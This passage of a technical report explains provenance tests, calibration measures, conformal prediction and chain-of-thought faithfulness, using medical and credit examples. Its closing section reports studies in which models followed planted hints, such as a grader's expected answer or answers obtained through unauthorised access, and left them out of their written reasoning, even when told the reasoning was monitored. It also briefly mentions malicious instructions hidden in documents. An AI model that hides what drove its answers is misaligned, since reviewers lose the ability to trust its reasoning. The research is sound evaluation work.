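#### Limits of the test

The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The researchers could replace a value in about 70% of answers in the main dataset, but in only 16.5% to 22% of answers in two datasets of long explanations and lists. Most of the values were dates.

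The rate also depends on how far the false value is from the true one. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the false year was off by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures whether a model departs from an implausible passage, which is often sensible. The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes reported the false value but added that it looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these cases as coming from the passages. Without these cases, the model's rate rises from 13.3% to 20.0%.

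An early version of the test left the titles unchanged, so a model could read the year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" even though the text below it now contained 2029. Correcting this reduced one model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

A reviewer of the medical system could run the same test by changing a figure in the guideline, such as the number of days of paracetamol after which a patient on warfarin needs a blood test. The new figure should be plausible and must replace the old one everywhere in the prompt. The reviewer should use a separate copy of the system so that no doctor sees the false figure.

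### Removing passages from the prompt

A reviewer can also delete a passage and check whether the model would still write the same statement. ContextCite, the software that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, automates this approach:

1. Divide the documents in the prompt into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of sentences and calculate the probability *p* that the model would write the same statement.
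3. Repeat this with other random selections, and convert each probability to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
4. Find the weighted sum of the sentences that best matches the log-odds, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.
5. Report the weights as each sentence's contribution.

ContextCite is close to LIME with sentences as the features. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest reduced the probability of the statement at least as much as deleting those chosen by the other methods. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, so it can help a reviewer see why a model gave strange advice.

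Deleting one passage at a time can mislead when two contain the same fact, just as deleting only the mention of warfarin did when the prompt also mentioned clotting tests. Suppose the guideline and the study both warn against ibuprofen:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the same answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Guideline only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Study only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
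| Neither | 0.20 | −1.39 |

Deleting either passage alone changes nothing, so each would score zero. ContextCite also deletes both together. If it used these four combinations without the penalty, each passage would get a weight of 1.79, which is the average log-odds with the passage minus the average without it.

If the model could also produce the warning from memory, and the probability were 0.90 in all four rows, every deletion method would give both passages a score of zero. But the model might still have followed the guideline. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce without any passages. When they changed the value in the passages, the model followed the change for 191 of those claims.

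Deleting the passage shows whether the model needed it, and substituting another shows whether the model would have followed a different one. A model can use a passage it doesn't need, so an unchanged answer after deletion is weak evidence that the passage had no influence. On the claims used by Abbas and colleagues, ContextCite did no better than chance at identifying those that came from the model's memory, although its developers didn't design it for that. A reviewer should report which test produced the result, for example "the answer followed the altered figure in nine of ten runs".

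### Why most warnings would be false alarms

Software can only imperfectly detect when an answer came from the model's memory. The best methods that Abbas and colleagues compared use the probability the model gives to a value with and without the passages. They scored about 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

As with automatic support checks, however, false alarms add up when the problem is uncommon. Suppose 8% of claims come from memory. The detector flags 70% of them, but it also wrongly flags 25% of the claims that came from the passages:

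| Per 1,000 claims | From memory | From the passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 230 | 286 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 690 | 714 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 56 of the 286 flags are right, or about 20%. For half of the flags to be right, the developer would have to reduce the false-positive rate from 25% to about 6% while still catching as many claims made from memory.

Whether 20% is good enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Abbas and colleagues show that flagging is worthwhile only if the share of correct flags exceeds

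1 / (1 + *c*)

where *c* is the cost of missing a claim from memory divided by the cost of a false flag. In this example *c* must be greater than 230/56, or about 4.1. In their own tests the share of correct flags never exceeded 45%, so flagging didn't pay when both mistakes were equally costly.

For now, a reviewer will probably learn more by using value substitution on a sample of questions to estimate how often the system answers from memory.

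### Tracing an answer to the training data

An answer from memory also originates somewhere in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that searches for exact matches between an answer and the full, published training data of the OLMo models. For the largest of these models, the search covers 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps those with the rarest combinations of words, and displays up to ten documents for each. A search takes about 4.5 seconds.

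In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the user can open web pages from the training data that contain the same words. This proves that the words were in the data, but not that those pages caused the answer. The developers also warn users not to treat the pages as citations or supporting evidence. In an answer about two drugs, for example, the phrase "raises the risk of serious bleeding" could match a page about a different pair.

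Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace had trouble finding the source of longer pieces of code after someone renamed the variables, because each new name broke up the matching text.

#### Influence functions

Influence functions address causation more directly. They estimate how the model's prediction would change if its developers removed one document from the training data and trained it again. Actually retraining a large model for every document would be impossible, so the software calculates

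influence = ∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and each ∇L is the direction of parameter change that alters L fastest. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply L curves around the trained parameters. The influence is large when training on the document moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the output more likely.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains why the estimate can be wrong. The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of L, which is rare for neural networks. Removing one document may also have no effect when thousands of others contain the same fact. To check the method, the researchers trained small models with and without sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and looked at which sentences the software ranked as influential. The sentences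 it ranked as influential were relevant on average, but some didn't have the property.

A document that influences a factual answer need not contain the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ordinary keyword search was better than TrackStar, a modern influence method, at finding documents that state a fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which introduced TrackStar, reports that influential documents and documents stating the fact overlap more as models grow. For the doctor, a list of influential training documents would be a poor substitute for a guideline, because even a correct list can consist of outdated or mistaken pages.

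### Signed records and data lineage

Another kind of provenance record shows where a file came from before it reached the model. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a publisher attach a signed record to a photograph, video or document. The record can name the publisher, list the edits and disclose the use of AI. It includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Software that opens the file recalculates the hash and checks the signature and whether it recognises the organisation that vouches for the signer.

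If someone alters a dose in a signed guideline, the file's hash no longer matches the one in its signed record. A valid record proves that the file hasn't changed since the holder of the signing key approved it. It doesn't prove that the content is true, since a company can sign a misleading leaflet and a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene. A missing record proves little, because many genuine files never had one and taking a screenshot usually removes it. Software that copies the guideline's text into a prompt normally doesn't copy the signature, so the signature can't show that the model used the text.

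Data lineage is an organisation's own record of where its data came from and what happened to it. For the medical answer, this record should include the question, the retrieved passages with their dates and versions, and the model version. It can prove that the guideline was in the prompt, which is the first of Wallat and colleagues' three conditions, but not that the guideline supports the answer or caused the model to give it.

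Lineage is more useful for the credit score, because the bank's software performs a fixed sequence of steps. The record might show that a debt of £4,000 came from a credit bureau's file, that the bureau matched the file to the applicant by name alone, and that a certain version of the model used the debt to calculate her score. If the bureau later admits that the file was faulty, the bank can find every applicant it affected. But every entry in the record can be accurate even if the debt isn't the applicant's. The reviewer can see that the name match is the step to check, but somebody still has to ask the lender whose debt it is.

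## Uncertainty statements and the bounds of confidence

The language model attached "90% confident" to its advice against ibuprofen. The doctor will probably take this to mean that nine in ten such answers are right, but a confidence figure can refer to at least four things:

- the probability that this answer is right
- the spread of a predicted quantity, such as a fall in blood pressure of 7 to 17 mmHg
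- agreement among repeated samples, if the model gave the same advice in nine runs out of ten
- confidence in the evidence, such as the quality of the studies behind the guideline.

One of these can be high while another is low. For example, a model that learned outdated advice may repeat it in all ten runs and be wrong every time.

### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

US intelligence analysts have to separate how likely an event is from how good the evidence is. Their rules are in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen. Analytic confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support that estimate. For likelihood, analysts choose from fixed terms:

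| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, assessments that combined the two had confused senior readers. "High confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread as "an attack is very unlikely". Analysts must also give the causes of their uncertainty, such as old or incomplete information.

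A medical answer could follow the same rules, as in this invented example: "Serious bleeding is unlikely during a two-day course. Confidence in this estimate is low, because the only study had 60 patients and excluded anyone over 75." A single percentage would leave out the study's size and age limit. Given both, a doctor with an 80-year-old patient would know to look for a better study.

### Calibration and its measures

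A confidence figure is calibrated if it agrees with the observed frequency, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. To measure this, a reviewer needs a set of answers that somebody has checked. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |average confidence in bin − share right in bin|

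The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

Unlike the other two measures, AUROC directly measures how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

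Three hypothetical tools give the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right. The answers fall into two groups: 76 of the 80 in the first are right, and 4 of the 20 in the second.

| Tool | Confidence for the group of 80 | Confidence for the group of 20 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| B | 95% | 20% | 0 | 0.070 | 0.875 |
| C | 99% | 90% | 0.172 | 0.169 | 0.875 |

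Tool A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check, because it reports its average accuracy every time. *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both warn about this case. Tool C's figures are far too high, but they rank the answers as well as tool B's do. A doctor with time to check only 20 answers would do better with C than with A, even though C has the worse Brier score.

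ECE also depends on how the confidence scores are binned. Suppose a tool gives 60% confidence to 50 answers, of which 90% are right, and 90% confidence to another 50, of which 60% are right. In a single bin from 50% to 100%, the average confidence and the share of right answers are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. With bins ten points wide, the ECE is 0.30. A reviewer should ask how many bins the developer used.

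### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The oldest common method uses the model's token probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so for a multiple-choice question the software can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For short written answers, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability of "true" (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024).

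Token probabilities are less informative after a model has reasoned in writing. If it has just written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with an analysis planned in advance. Many commercial providers also withhold token probabilities. Some developers then use a second, open model to score the text, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the second model's uncertainty.

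A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but the numbers tend to be round. On one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% of those from models designed to reason at length before answering.

Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities or a model's stated confidence is the more accurate measure of its uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in favour of token probabilities. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study in which stated confidence was more reliable for models trained on human feedback. Michael and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-4o and two Llama models and found similar calibration error, with stated confidence often slightly better. The choice of method probably matters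 less than testing it on the questions it will be used for.

A model's stated confidence can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that it fell by 0.17 after a user tried to persuade the model of something false, although the researchers had predicted a rise. Stated confidence and a measure taken from the model's internal signals also responded to different parts of the user's message. This comparison was exploratory, but it is a reason not to treat the two as measures of the same thing.

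#### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how far the answers agree. Counting identical texts would overstate the disagreement, because a model can phrase the same advice in many ways. Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Generate K answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if an entailment model finds that each implies the other.
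3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, pₖ.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Suppose that eight of ten answers advise against ibuprofen, one allows a short course, and one allows it with a drug to protect the stomach. The entropy is

−(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.64

Dividing by log 10, the maximum for ten answers, gives 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the software had compared wording and all ten texts differed, the result would have been 1.

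According to *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), semantic entropy targets confabulations, the statements a model makes up when it lacks knowledge. These tend to vary from run to run, but a mistake the model learned in training may not vary at all, in which case the entropy is zero. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. An agreement rate of 80% does not mean an 80% chance of being right, so a developer still has to compare agreement with accuracy on checked answers.

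### Recent calibration results

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, and most models were underconfident on easy ones.

One test isolates the effect of difficulty. Each model received a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at death, and gave a probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. US life tables gave the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the average was 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%. The reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037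 against 0.150.

A hospital that checks calibration on textbook questions could therefore find the model underconfident, then rely on it for difficult cases where it is overconfident. The overall averages may also make the models look better calibrated than they are. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced a set of 230 logic problems to 86. They also dropped 54 replies that hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", though some of these may have expressed uncertainty well.

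More recent models vary widely. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time would score

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

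Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is thin at the top of the table, where the two leading models have the same score to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it can't cleanly separate the two. The gap between the best and worst models is much more convincing, and it matters to a developer who plans to save money by switching to a smaller model.

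The most extreme overconfidence comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance on each (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved nine (10.3%). Its expected calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

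The estimates still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the AUROC is imprecise. The model's choice of problems also makes it look worse, because a list of problems with high estimates will include many that it overestimated. The model was also predicting whether it could find a proof, whereas the doctor wants to know whether a finished answer is right.

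None of these studies measures how often the medical system is right when it reports 90% confidence. The doctor asks questions in free text, and the answers depend on retrieved documents as well as the model, so the hospital has to measure this itself.

### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into ranges or sets with a chosen coverage, meaning the share of cases in which they contain the true value. It works with any model. Take one that predicts how far a patient's blood pressure will fall on a drug. With 99 patients whose results are known, and who played no part in training the model, a developer who wants 90% coverage would:

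1. calculate the model's error for each of the 99 patients, ignoring the sign
2. sort the errors from smallest to largest
3. take the error in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90 as the threshold
4. report each new prediction plus or minus that threshold.

If the 90th smallest error is 5 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 12, the range is 7 to 17.

This works because, if the new patient is no different in kind from the other 99, the new patient's still unknown error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the errors are ranked. The chance that it is no larger than the threshold is therefore 90 in 100. In general, the threshold is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the error rate. With fewer than nine cases, a 90% target requires a position beyond the last case, so the range has to be infinite.

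The 90% is also an average over the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. With one set of 99 patients, long-run coverage could easily be 87% or 93%.

For a classification, the method produces a set of labels. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) defines each label's score as 1 minus its probability and includes every label whose score is at or below the threshold. The loan applicant's scores are 0.77 for "default" and 0.23 for "repay". With a threshold of 0.80, her set contains both labels, which means the model can't rule out either. With a threshold of 0.60, it contains only "repay".

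The range in her letter, 0.17 to 0.30, is a different kind of statement because it concerns the probability of default, which nobody observes. No outcome can therefore show whether the range contained the true value. If the bank got the range by retraining the model on random samples of its records, it shows how much her score depends on the sample. It doesn't cover mistakes that all the retrained models share.

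Coverage alone doesn't make a prediction set useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but the sets are then random selections of labels, large enough to include the right one 90% of the time. A reviewer should ask for the sets' average size as well as their coverage.

#### Coverage on average and coverage for one person

The guarantee is for the average case. Suppose that the ranges contain the true value for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and for 45% of the rest. Overall coverage is

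0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The developer can truthfully report that the range is right 90% of the time, even though it is usually wrong for one patient in ten. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of ranges that are never right for patients under 25 but are right often enough for older patients to make up for it.

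A 90% guarantee for each patient's exact characteristics would be better, but Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. When inputs are continuous and no two patients are exactly alike, any method with such a guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average length at almost every input. This is because patients exactly like a given patient could respond quite differently from everyone measured so far, and no finite set of data can rule that out.

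A weaker guarantee, 95% coverage for every possible subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients, is hardly easier to achieve. Barber and colleagues prove that it requires ranges about as wide as those with 99.5% coverage overall. A developer can instead name a few groups in advance, such as patients under 25, and calculate a separate threshold for each. The reviewer should ask for coverage by group, especially for groups in which a mistake would do more harm.

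#### When the conditions change

The argument about the 100 positions assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of what the developer observes. A new patient population or a change in a technical setting can break this assumption. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and questions the same and changed only the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and the quantization, which stores its parameters with fewer bits to save memory.

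In a test of eight small language models on difficult multiple-choice questions, with a coverage target of 90%, coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings differed, it averaged 63.9% and fell to 50.8% in the worst case. In other cases, the same kind of mismatch did little harm or even raised coverage, so a reviewer can't apply a standard correction. Recalibrating after each change in settings is safer. A developer who can't know the settings in advance can calibrate under each one and use the largest threshold, though this produces larger prediction sets.

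A model's uncertainty estimates can become much less reliable when it is applied to a new population. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease using data from 400 patients in India, then applied them to 97 patients in Boston. Coverage fell from 80–98% on held-out Indian patients to 21–25% in Boston, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.68–0.76.

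Eniolade designed this as a stress test, and it was harsh. Seven of the 24 features were missing from the Boston records and had to be filled in with typical values from India, where 62.5% of the patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. The results therefore don't show how much coverage usually falls when a model moves to another hospital. But the failure was not visible in the prediction sets. One model's set for each Boston patient contained a single label, which indicates confidence, yet its coverage was 23.7%, the same as if it had labelled everyone as ill.

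### Out-of-scope inputs and abstention

Confidence figures are therefore least reliable on inputs unlike those the developer tested, which is where people need them most. NIST's knowledge limits principle requires a system to decline such inputs, but the system needs a separate check to recognise them. In the kidney example, a simple rule that rejects records with missing features would have caught every Boston patient. For the medical system, the check might be whether the retrieved guideline covers the patient's age.

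A system can decline to answer a question within its scope when its confidence is low. If tool B answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, it answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 95% of them right. It passes the other 20, including 4 that it would have got right, to a person. Tool A can't improve its accuracy this way, because its confidence never varies. Tool C can match tool B if the developer sets its cut-off at 95%.

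Calibration matters when the cut-off comes from the costs. Abstaining is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of abstaining

where p is the probability that the answer is right. If a wrong answer costs five times as much as a referral, the system should abstain when p is below 80%. Tool B would refer its 20 doubtful answers. Tool C would refer none, because it gives them 90%, although four-fifths of them are wrong.

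A system may refuse to answer for reasons other than uncertainty. In ConfidenceBench, models refused most often when a question asked for a particular word from a well-known book, and most of those refusals were about copyright. A reviewer should read a sample of refusals and report the share of questions the system declines next to its accuracy on the rest. Otherwise, a developer can raise the accuracy figure by making the system decline more questions.

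### Uncertainty about the explanation

Confidence in an output doesn't account for uncertainty in its explanation. A bank may know an applicant's score exactly, because its model produced it, but have only a rough estimate of how much her card balances contributed. If the software estimates SHAP values from samples, the bank can repeat the calculation and report ranges, such as +0.07 to +0.11 for balances and +0.04 to +0.08 for credit history. Since these ranges overlap, the bank should check how often balances rank first across the repeated runs before calling them the main reason. The ranges cover only sampling error, not the effect of the choice of baseline or whether the attributions are stable for similar applicants.

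Tests of provenance need the same care. If the answer followed the altered figure in nine of ten runs, the observed rate is 90%, but with so few runs the 95% interval is about 60% to 98%.

### How people read uncertainty

A well-calibrated figure helps only if its reader understands it. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people attach very different numbers to the same words, and negative phrases such as "unlikely" are less precise than positive ones. The paper lists five expressions whose meanings are similar enough across studies for a standard scale: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Even these need to be defined in numbers, because a patient might be surprised that "unlikely" in ICD 203 can mean a 40% chance.

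When an answer contains no statement of uncertainty, people judge it by its style. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people how likely it was that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were right. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information that was missing from the explanations.

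Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Explanations that included "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, while those that included "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People's estimates were more accurate when the researchers selected only cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, though this was a reanalysis of existing data rather than a new experiment. People's own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to correct the model.

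A more recent experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), found a larger effect. Participants read a reply to an instruction to place a puzzle piece and rated how likely it was that the piece was in the right place. Hedged replies lowered the average rating from 77.6 to 56.1 out of 100. Participants rated right placements 27.7 points higher than wrong ones when the replies were hedged, but rated both about the same when the replies were generic. Only 36% of the placements were right, so the ratings for hedged replies were still too high. In an exploratory group of 42 people who read "self-hedged" replies, ratings also fell, but the gap between right and wrong placements was only 8.8 points. Doubtful wording can therefore make people more cautious without helping them much to identify mistakes.

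Explaining why an AI is uncertain may add little. An experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared people who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. Their average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale. It differed by only about a quarter of a point depending on whether the AI's certainty was high or low. Reasons can still be useful, since a doctor who knows that a study excluded patients over 75 can look for another study. The experiment measured how confident people felt and how much they thought they relied on the AI, not whether they would look further.

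### What a sufficient statement names

"90% confident" and "0.17 to 0.30" are not sufficient for the doctor or the applicant because they don't say what the figures refer to. A sufficient statement names the event, the population, the method and the conditions. These versions use invented results:

| Part | Medical answer | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Two pharmacists judge the advice correct | The borrower defaults within 12 months |
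| Population | Questions about drug interactions in adults | Applicants with at least two years of domestic credit history |
| Method | Of 200 answers with a stated confidence of 90%, 166 were right: 83%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 88% | The bank retrained the model on 500 random samples of its records, and 90% of the resulting scores were between 0.17 and 0.30 |
| Conditions | This model version and its settings, with the guidelines in force in May 2026 | This model version, with loans made from 2022 to 2024 |

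The doctor doesn't need to see the full uncertainty statement on the screen. "Right about 83% of the time for adults" may be enough, along with a separate sentence on the quality of the evidence and a link to the rest. The hospital can use the full statement to tell when the figure no longer applies. If the hospital switches to a compressed copy of the model to save memory, or starts using the system for children, it should remove the 83% figure until the pharmacists have checked a new sample.

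## Explanations that the model writes itself

The medical answer comes with a paragraph on how warfarin and ibuprofen affect bleeding. The language model wrote this paragraph the same way it wrote the answer, one likely word after another, so the paragraph may be plausible without being faithful. Many researchers still treat such text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 papers that use chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. About a quarter presented chain of thought as a way to interpret the model, as did 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

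### What a reviewer can see

"Rationale" can refer to different texts, and a reviewer can't always see all of them.

| Text | When the model writes it | What a reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Before the answer | All of it, if the organisation runs an open model itself; with a commercial model, perhaps only a summary or nothing |
| Summary of the reasoning | After the reasoning it summarises | The summary, but not what it leaves out |
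| Explanation on request | After the answer | All of it, but not whether it matches the earlier reasoning |

According to the technology site All Things How, Claude Opus 4.7 leaves its reasoning out of responses to developers by default, though they can request a summary. A hospital that builds on such a model can't compare the summary with the original reasoning.

The order of the explanation and the answer matters because a language model generates new text based on the text before it. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore influence it, but an explanation written afterwards can't. The later explanation may still be accurate if the same facts shaped both. It may also resemble a post-rationalised citation, which points to a source that fits the answer but wasn't used to produce it. If a bank asks a language model to write reasons for a credit model's score, the text isn't a self-explanation,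 because the language model had no part in producing the score.

### Planting a cue

Much of the evidence on faithfulness comes from experiments in which researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete account of the reasoning would mention it.

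Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they gave models difficult reasoning problems with biased prompts. For example, some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others arranged the right answers to earlier examples in a pattern. The biases systematically shifted the models' answers but were never mentioned in their written reasoning.

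In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models questions from two academic tests, with six kinds of hint planted in them. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that a rationale is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. Five of the hints added text to the question, and with these the models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

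| Content of the hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models least often acknowledged the hints that a doctor is most likely to give by accident. A doctor who writes "I think a short course of ibuprofen is fine" may sway the answer and then read a rationale that discusses only pharmacology.

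These rates depend heavily on how researchers judge the text. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A keyword search backed by three other models gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and 97.3% for the professor's opinion. Young also found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. A reviewer therefore can't apply a rate from one study to another setting.

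A separate keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, although final answers may be too short to include it. Either way, a doctor who sees only the answer learns about far fewer influences than a reviewer who has the full reasoning.

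#### Cues in retrieved documents

The medical system gets much of its material from documents and records, so a cue may never appear in the doctor's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions that came with information about the user's preferences, such as their political views. The information was either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, and it either stated the preference or implied it, as a set of emails might.

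The researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is stricter than checking for a mention. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and less often when it was only implied. The quantity that matters most to a reviewer is the share of all answers that follow the preference without a record of the decision:

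share that follow it × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the decision appears in the reasoning for 40% of those, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers follow the preference without the decision appearing in the reasoning. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between the two sources.

Answers matched the planted preference only about half the time, so some matches may have been coincidences with no decision to record. If preferences from tools influence answers less, this could explain part of the gap. Even so, a hospital should plant test cues in the patient's record as well as in the question.

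### Changing the reasoning

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that Turpin and colleagues observed the reasoning without intervening in it. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut Claude's reasoning short, added mistakes to it and reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied considerably by task.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used tests of this kind to challenge the cue test, which had labelled at least 80% of the reasoning from three small models unfaithful. When they substituted three dots for the reasoning that had failed the cue test, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. They also trained the models to forget individual steps of the reasoning. For one model, at least half of the rationales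 they could test contained a step that affected the answer.

They conclude that a missing hint can mean that the rationale is incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text has to compress a computation spread across a whole network. If so, generating more rationales should eventually produce one that mentions the hint. They measure this with

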